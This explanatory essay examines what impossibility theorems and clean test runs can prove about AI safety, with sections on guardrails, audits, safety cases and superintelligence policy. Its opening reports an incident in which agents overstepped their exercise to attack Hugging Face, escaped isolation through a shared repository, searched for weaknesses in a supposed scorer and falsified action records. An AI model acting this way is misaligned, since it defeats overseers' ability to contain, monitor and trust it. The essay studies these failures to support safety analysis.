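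Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked 10 to 30 transcripts and found strong evidence of this. It found no case in which an agent decided the attack was an intended part of the exercise. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a person.

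Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that a scorer would examine how they obtained the string. They therefore also looked for gaps in this supposed check and developed ways to falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified entries, all of which appeared to be small tests.

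This is good evidence that capable agents may knowingly leave their allowed scope and search for weaknesses in the checks on them, but weaker evidence about how common such behaviour is. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the main model was an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent", and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. The exercises had also asked the agents to hack something, though not Hugging Face.

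The incident does not illustrate any of the undecidability proofs, which need a program whose behaviour depends on a possibly endless computation or on its checker's own verdict. The agents had limited budgets, and a computer can recognise and block a connection to Hugging Face's servers when it happens, without predicting what an arbitrary program would do. The isolation failed because the agents shared a software repository through which they could leave messages and reach the internet. Better isolation could close that route, although the incident suggests that capable agents will look for others.

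### What a run of clean tests proves

If checks can't remove every error, developers need to know how many errors may remain. Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The probability that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still gives a clean run at least a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The number 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates agents trained by reinforcement learning, uses the same formula at 90% confidence, so about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show that the failure rate is at most 5%.

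The table gives the 95% bound for larger numbers of tests and applies it to a system that takes a billion actions a day.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 per thousand | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 per billion | 3 |

The real rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests alone can't show this. One failure in a million tests would raise the bound to about 4.7 per million.

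Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result, one with no harmful output, should change someone's mind. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model produces harmful output for one prompt in 100 or one in 200. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set, is about 14 times less likely at the higher rate, so it is strong evidence for the lower one. If the possible rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, a clean run is still 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, so the tester learns very little.

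If the worse of two possible models fails on fewer than about 1.4 in 100,000 prompts, a test of 100,000 prompts with no failures cuts the odds that the tested model is the worse one by less than half. Kaur checked eight sets of safety tests against this kind of limit and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

A skilled search for failures can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of attackers would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the unsafe model failed once per 1,000 prompts and the safe one once per 2,000, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. Testers would first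 have to establish the team's success rates, perhaps by trying it on models they know to be unsafe, because a failed attack is evidence of safety only if the attack works more often on unsafe models than on safe ones.

Once testers have found some failures, they need to know how likely a new kind is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates an upper bound on this probability and updates it after each test, so testing can stop once the bound is low enough. Without an assumption about the inputs, nobody can set a useful bound before seeing the results, because the remaining failures may be spread over so many rare kinds that even a long series of tests finds hardly any of them.

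### Failures that occur together

The bound of 3/n assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose testers write 1,000 scenarios and produce 1,000 versions of each. If all versions of a scenario pass or fail together, the million tests provide only as much information as 1,000 tests, and the upper bound is 3 per thousand instead of 3 per million.

It also matters what counts as one test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies bounds on the probability that an agent completes a multi-step task within a limited number of attempts. In a simple case, an agent that fails all 1,000 test attempts could still have a 0.3% chance of success on each attempt. If it then made 100 independent attempts, it would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

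Failures in real use may be even less independent than tests, because copies of a model have the same weights and can react to the same trigger. An average of 3,000 failures a day could mean 3,000 every day, or none for 999 days and then 3 million on one day. People might be able to cope with 3,000 failures a day but be overwhelmed by 3 million in one day.

Agents can also influence one another. METR looked at 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and found that more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Testing the agents separately would not have revealed this. Großmann makes a similar point about systems that copy themselves, where one failure can spread to many others. He also argues that competition may favour systems whose behaviour helps them persist or perform better at the expense of alignment.

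Backup checks also have to make different mistakes. If two checks each miss one dangerous action in 1,000 and their errors are independent, only one in a million will get past both.

### Tests that differ from real use

A clean test run gives little evidence about situations the tests leave out, because the bound it supports holds only for use that resembles the tests. If one real use in 1,000 is of a kind the testers never tried, and the system fails in half of those cases, it fails 500 times per million uses, which is more than 150 times the bound from a million clean tests.

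Attackers make this problem worse because they choose their inputs. If only one prompt in a trillion causes harm, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but anyone who discovers it can use it repeatedly and share it. Models that recognise tests may also behave differently in real use, and retraining can change a model's behaviour.

Developers can reduce some of these differences by drawing test cases from recent real use and continuing to sample after release. They still need a way to recognise failures. If a harmful answer looks acceptable to whoever scores the tests, a million tests may record no failures even though some of the answers were harmful.

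### How low does the rate have to be?

For large airliners, American and European regulators set a target probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would cause a catastrophe. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Manufacturers instead rely on backup systems, analysis of how parts can fail, tests of those parts and experience with earlier aircraft.

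Nuclear regulators often use probabilities per reactor per year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, uses a benchmark of about one in 10,000 for serious core damage. This is much higher than the aviation target, but it covers a whole year, and the containment building may still keep such an accident from harming the public.

These figures don't carry over directly to AI. A system that failed once per billion actions would fail about once a day if it took a billion actions a day. But most of its failures might be trivial, such as a wrong date in an email. The relevant measure is the number of failures multiplied by the share that cause serious harm.

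At 3 failures per million actions, the same system would fail about 1.1 million times a year. If one in a million of those failures caused a catastrophe, there would be about one catastrophe a year, but if only one in a trillion did, there would be about one every million years. A million tests without a failure are compatible with both outcomes, so we can't tell from the number of tests alone whether the system is safe enough.

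Großmann considers the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough. He agrees that many uses don't require perfect behaviour, but argues that rare failures can accumulate and spread, so making each one unlikely may not be enough. This is a good reason to count total harm, though it doesn't show that every failure rate above zero is too high.

The tolerable error rate is much lower when harm is irreversible, because people can't use the first accident to prevent the next. But irreversibility doesn't justify Yampolskiy's demand for 100% certainty, which no physical system can meet. Developers could instead set separate error limits for different actions, with far stricter ones for operating a power grid than for drafting a letter.

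Whoever sets limits on failure rates would need records of failures and near misses, the number of actions of each kind, and the harm that followed. Exercises with planted failures could show how often operators notice a problem and reverse it in time. Running many copies together would show whether failures cluster more than they would if they were independent. If operators caught nearly all serious failures and the rest stayed isolated, a higher failure rate might be acceptable. If one failure often triggered others before anyone could respond, even one failure per billion actions could be too many. People would still have to decide how much of the remaining risk is worth taking for the benefits, and those exposed to the risk may answer differently from those who profit from the system.

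## What the theorems change in safety practice and policy

Developers rely on tests, proofs, filters, audits and written arguments to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The theorems rule out some guarantees for each of these activities, but weaker guarantees may still be achievable, so the work remains useful.

| Activity | Promise that nobody can keep | Weaker promise that remains |
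|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment tests | A system that passes finitely many tests will behave well everywhere else | The failure rate is probably below a stated limit in use that resembles the tests |
| Formal verification | One checker will always give an answer, and the right one, about every program | This system meets this specification if the stated assumptions hold |
| Guardrails | A fast filter outside the model will stop every harmful request to any model and let ordinary requests through | The filter stops most known attacks and makes new ones expensive to find |
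| Outside audits | Auditors who can only question a system will detect any hidden behaviour | Auditors with enough access can find some faults and check the developer's evidence |
| Safety cases | Evidence from tests and filters shows that harm is impossible | The evidence makes a good case that the risk is acceptable for a stated use |

The limit on formal verification is as certain as the halting theorem, while the limit on guardrails depends on unproven cryptographic assumptions that most experts believe. No impossibility theorem applies directly to audits and safety cases, but they are subject to the limits of the evidence they use.

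### Tests and proofs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's alignment. It also began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

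No theorem predicted these particular failures. But if a system's behaviour outside the tests could be anything, the new evaluations will have gaps too. A developer can still promise to release a system in stages and keep looking for failures. This works well for problems that start small, but it works badly if the first failure is already a disaster.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that formal verification faces a further limit, because a richer specification language can't restore the stronger promise. First-order logic has a proof system that captures every valid inference, but its descriptions of the whole numbers also fit unintended structures. Second-order logic, which can also make statements about every set of objects, can describe the whole numbers exactly, but no mechanical proof system captures all of its valid inferences. He concludes that any framework able to describe a Turing-complete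 AI leaves some true statements about the AI's safety unproved.

This limit affects engineers only if they need to prove one of those statements. Often they can redesign the system so that an easier statement is enough, such as "this software never opens a network connection". Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence that a system is unsafe, though it is a good reason not to certify it.

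### Guardrails and NIST's advice

Guardrails are the filters, rules and monitors that developers put around a model to block prohibited requests and outputs. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient outside filter can reliably tell harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones for some models. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (one written to make a model break its rules).

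Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way, but they still regard the result as a warning because weaknesses that looked artificial have turned out to be real before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum through a flaw that had seemed a theoretical edge case.

Ball and colleagues also use the result against a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to guard AI agents with an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals. They object that a guardrail weaker than the agent will miss some harmful prompts. If the guardrail is equally capable, they see no reason to use the untrusted agent at all. One possible reason is that the agent can carry out tasks that the guardrail can't. Their broader conclusion, that developers can't make a model safe from outside alone, applies mainly to filters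 that judge content. Moon and Varshney's verified framework, by contrast, can block an unauthorised payment without judging whether the payment is a good idea.

Vassilev concludes more than he proves. He adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The checker can't prove that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than some number n, but a filter doesn't need this information to identify the prompt as unacceptable. There are also finite guardrails that no prompt can defeat, such as one that rejects everything or one that accepts only a short list of requests with harmless answers. If a model reads prompts of limited length, even a complete list of the unacceptable ones is finite, though far too long to write down.

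The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Apostol Vassilev works, makes three recommendations in its account of the proof. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, should constantly search for new adversarial prompts before real attackers find them. Developers should keep updating their guardrails against what the red teams discover. Organisations should prepare to limit the impact of successful attacks and recover quickly.

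This advice is good even if the proof doesn't establish that every useful guardrail can be breached. Vassilev cites 2025 research in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, and that research is a better reason than Gödel's theorem to expect more breaches.

NIST's stated goal is to make finding a new weakness cost more than attackers can afford. If finding one costs £100,000 and a thief could make £20,000 from it, the thief has no reason to try. But if the same weakness works against ten companies, the thief could make £200,000, and NIST warns that attackers often reuse weaknesses this way. A hostile government may not care about profit. Limiting the damage an attack can do helps against both thieves and governments. If a payment system lets an AI agent spend at most £500, an attacker who takes over the agent can steal at most £500 through that system, whatever prompt they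 used.

### Outside audits

Ball and colleagues conclude that black-box access, in which people can query a model but can't examine its architecture or weights, isn't enough to guarantee safety. This fits Anthropic's auditing exercise, in which the team that could only converse with the model failed. Auditors should therefore state in their reports what access they had, because finding no problems is much weaker evidence of safety if they could only ask the model questions.

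The industry is discussing common rules for audits. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up a standards body without government oversight, to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A Chinese account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that SAFA would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors.

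The planners haven't decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or how it would share the work with the US government's testing centre. They don't expect its first evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear that it could become a barrier to competitors, and one person who had worked with an earlier industry forum doubted that such bodies solve the underlying problem. Accreditation would be more useful if it required access to a model's internals and training records, because even competent auditors can't make up for evidence they aren't shown.

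### Safety cases

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. Neither definition requires harm to be impossible, so the theorems don't rule out meeting either one. In *Safety Cases*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue that safety cases can help show decision-makers that a system is safe, though questions remain about how to construct and use them.

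OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

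The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but only during reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. Several address weaknesses that the theorems about behaviour describe. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set a level of recognition that blocks further progress. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions in that reasoning. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

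A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives further details. After a training team writes its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the run. A run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a problem such as a newly found security flaw might invalidate the case, OpenAI would start a plan for pausing all affected runs.

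The theorems could be of most direct use in the dissenting report. Suppose a team argues in its safety case that a model will never attack outside systems because it has passed a million tests. The dissenter can answer that the tests support only a bound on the failure rate. If the team instead argues that the model can't reach outside systems because the computers it runs on have no outside connection, the dissenter has to look for a connection that the team missed. In either case, the dissenter doesn't have to predict everything the model might do.

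But the reviewers in this process work for the company that wants to train the model. 卜 reports that auditors would get enough access to check whether the safety case is valid, which helps if they are independent. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts whether the guidelines would be enough but thinks OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of present practice if it fully followed them.

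OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring. It considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it tests the isolation by having its strongest models try to break out. It uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any one of them.

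Current law also requires less than proof. Ball and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires extensive risk assessment and management for high-risk uses. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or are classed as posing systemic risk under the EU Act. It describes how the company assesses and reduces risk, and draws on emerging standards such as ISO 42001. OpenAI (2026) says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

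In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for OpenAI that the United States should adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on a model's capabilities. The theorems imply that a regulator enforcing such a law can't promise to approve every safe system and no unsafe one. It could limit approval to systems that come with a proof of some stated property, as Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper does, but for a broad property like "never causes harm" this would probably amount to a ban. Most legislators will therefore have to decide how much risk to allow and what evidence is good enough.

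### Do the theorems show that nobody should build superintelligence?

Yampolskiy thinks that people should not build a superintelligence. His case has roughly this form:

1. People can't fully control a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence that people don't fully control could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers.
3. The possible benefits don't justify taking that risk.
4. Therefore, nobody should build one.

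The theorems support only the claim about full control, and only if "full" means perfect. They don't show how likely a catastrophe is or how much risk the benefits would justify. Suppose someone values the benefits of a superintelligence at 1 and the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000. Building it is then worthwhile on average if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,001. A proof that nobody can guarantee safety shows at most that we can't establish that this probability is zero, which leaves open whether it is one in ten or one in a trillion.

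Yampolskiy could reply that human extinction is infinitely bad, so any probability of it above zero is too high. But the same reasoning also rules out not building a superintelligence, if one has any chance of preventing extinction from another cause, such as an engineered disease. Since both choices then risk an infinite loss, the argument favours neither, and people still have to compare the probabilities.

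His conclusion may still be right. Someone who puts the risk at 5% has a strong reason to oppose building a superintelligence without appealing to the halting problem. The attack on Hugging Face is more relevant evidence than any of the proofs because it shows what capable agents have done. The theorems do undermine one plan that would otherwise make building a superintelligence look safer, which is to build whatever system performs best and then rely on a perfect checker to decide whether to switch it on.

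The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, wants to stop AI development until researchers have solved the alignment problem. Großmann quotes its statement that extinction from AI is "a live possibility". If the problem has no solution, a halt on these terms would last forever. Whether the problem has a solution depends on what counts as one. No method will ever certify every aligned program and reject every other, but there might be a method for building one system that people have good reason to trust. Any treaty or law that makes a halt conditional on safety would have to specify which of these it requires.

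### Limiting capability instead

Yao draws a less drastic conclusion from his results on the difficulty of verification, recommending as one response that developers keep AI systems weak enough to check. He also argues that no system can be both "AI" and "safety-critical", because engineers certify safety-critical systems by enumerating the possible cases, and AI by definition works where nobody can enumerate them. This is true only because of how he defines the terms. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are both AI and safety-critical in the ordinary sense, and verifiers can prove some of their properties without listing every case.

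The theorems about verification also don't justify a limit on capability, because a more capable system isn't always harder to check. An argument for such a limit needs the further premise that the methods developers use produce systems that get harder to understand as they get more capable.

OpenAI has proposed its own limit on roughly this basis. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggest common standards that limit how far a superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The criteria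 at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which OpenAI says gets harder as capability increases.

The companies would need a way to measure capability. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without approaching the limit. InfoCom adds that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

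OpenAI also argues for continuing development. It says that commercial competition gives users more choice and keeps power from becoming concentrated, and that common standards would let companies develop better models without putting more careful companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it profits from continued development, but the competition it describes is a real problem for any developer that stops alone.

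### Safety as continuing work

Großmann draws a different conclusion from many of the same theorems. He argues that alignment isn't well defined, that it can't be solved where it can be defined, and that solving it wouldn't be enough to make society safe. He therefore sees safety as ongoing work and opposes waiting for a solution that may never come.

Großmann also warns against defining alignment by hindsight. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000, in line with everything its users wanted and knew. If transformers later caused serious harm, someone who judged by outcomes could call the system misaligned. Großmann compares the case to negligence law, which judges an action by what the person could have known at the time. Developers should likewise set the alignment target before they assess a system. But the target may shift, because AI systems can change their users'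 values.

The title of Großmann's paper, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, is stronger than his argument about solvability. He accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions and that the theorems describe worst cases. He denies only that anyone can guarantee alignment across open-ended use. The theorems support that denial if a guarantee has to come from a general procedure, but they don't rule out a proof for a particular system.

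His argument that alignment isn't sufficient rests on how systems interact, not on the impossibility theorems. He cites work by Shen and colleagues, who built organisations of several AI agents from models trained to follow the same ethical principles. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. In another study, Bajaj and colleagues substantially changed a group's decisions by changing only the order in which the agents interacted. Actions that are acceptable individually can also cause harm in large numbers. For example, a million AI-written comments on a proposed regulation could overwhelm an office that expects a few hundred.

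Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. A defender of alignment could say that a truly aligned agent would notice that the office was overwhelmed and stop. But it could do so only if it knew what the other agents were doing, which is a reason to monitor the whole group as well as each system. Großmann wants developers and institutions to continue this monitoring after deployment, keep reassessing which uses need restrictions, and ensure that the people who deploy agents can be identified and held accountable.

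The main reason for these recommendations is that AI systems and societies keep changing. Even a perfect certificate would cover only the specification people wrote at the time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", are more optimistic that people and institutions will mediate its effects. Großmann agrees that institutions matter, but replies that they also adapt to AI in ways that can create new risks.

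Continuing work is a good policy only if people can correct their mistakes. Großmann and Yampolskiy disagree about whether they can, and no impossibility theorem can settle that disagreement. A company can withdraw a faulty system for sorting job applications and review the decisions it made, but it may be unable to do this with a system that has copied itself onto computers the company can't reach.
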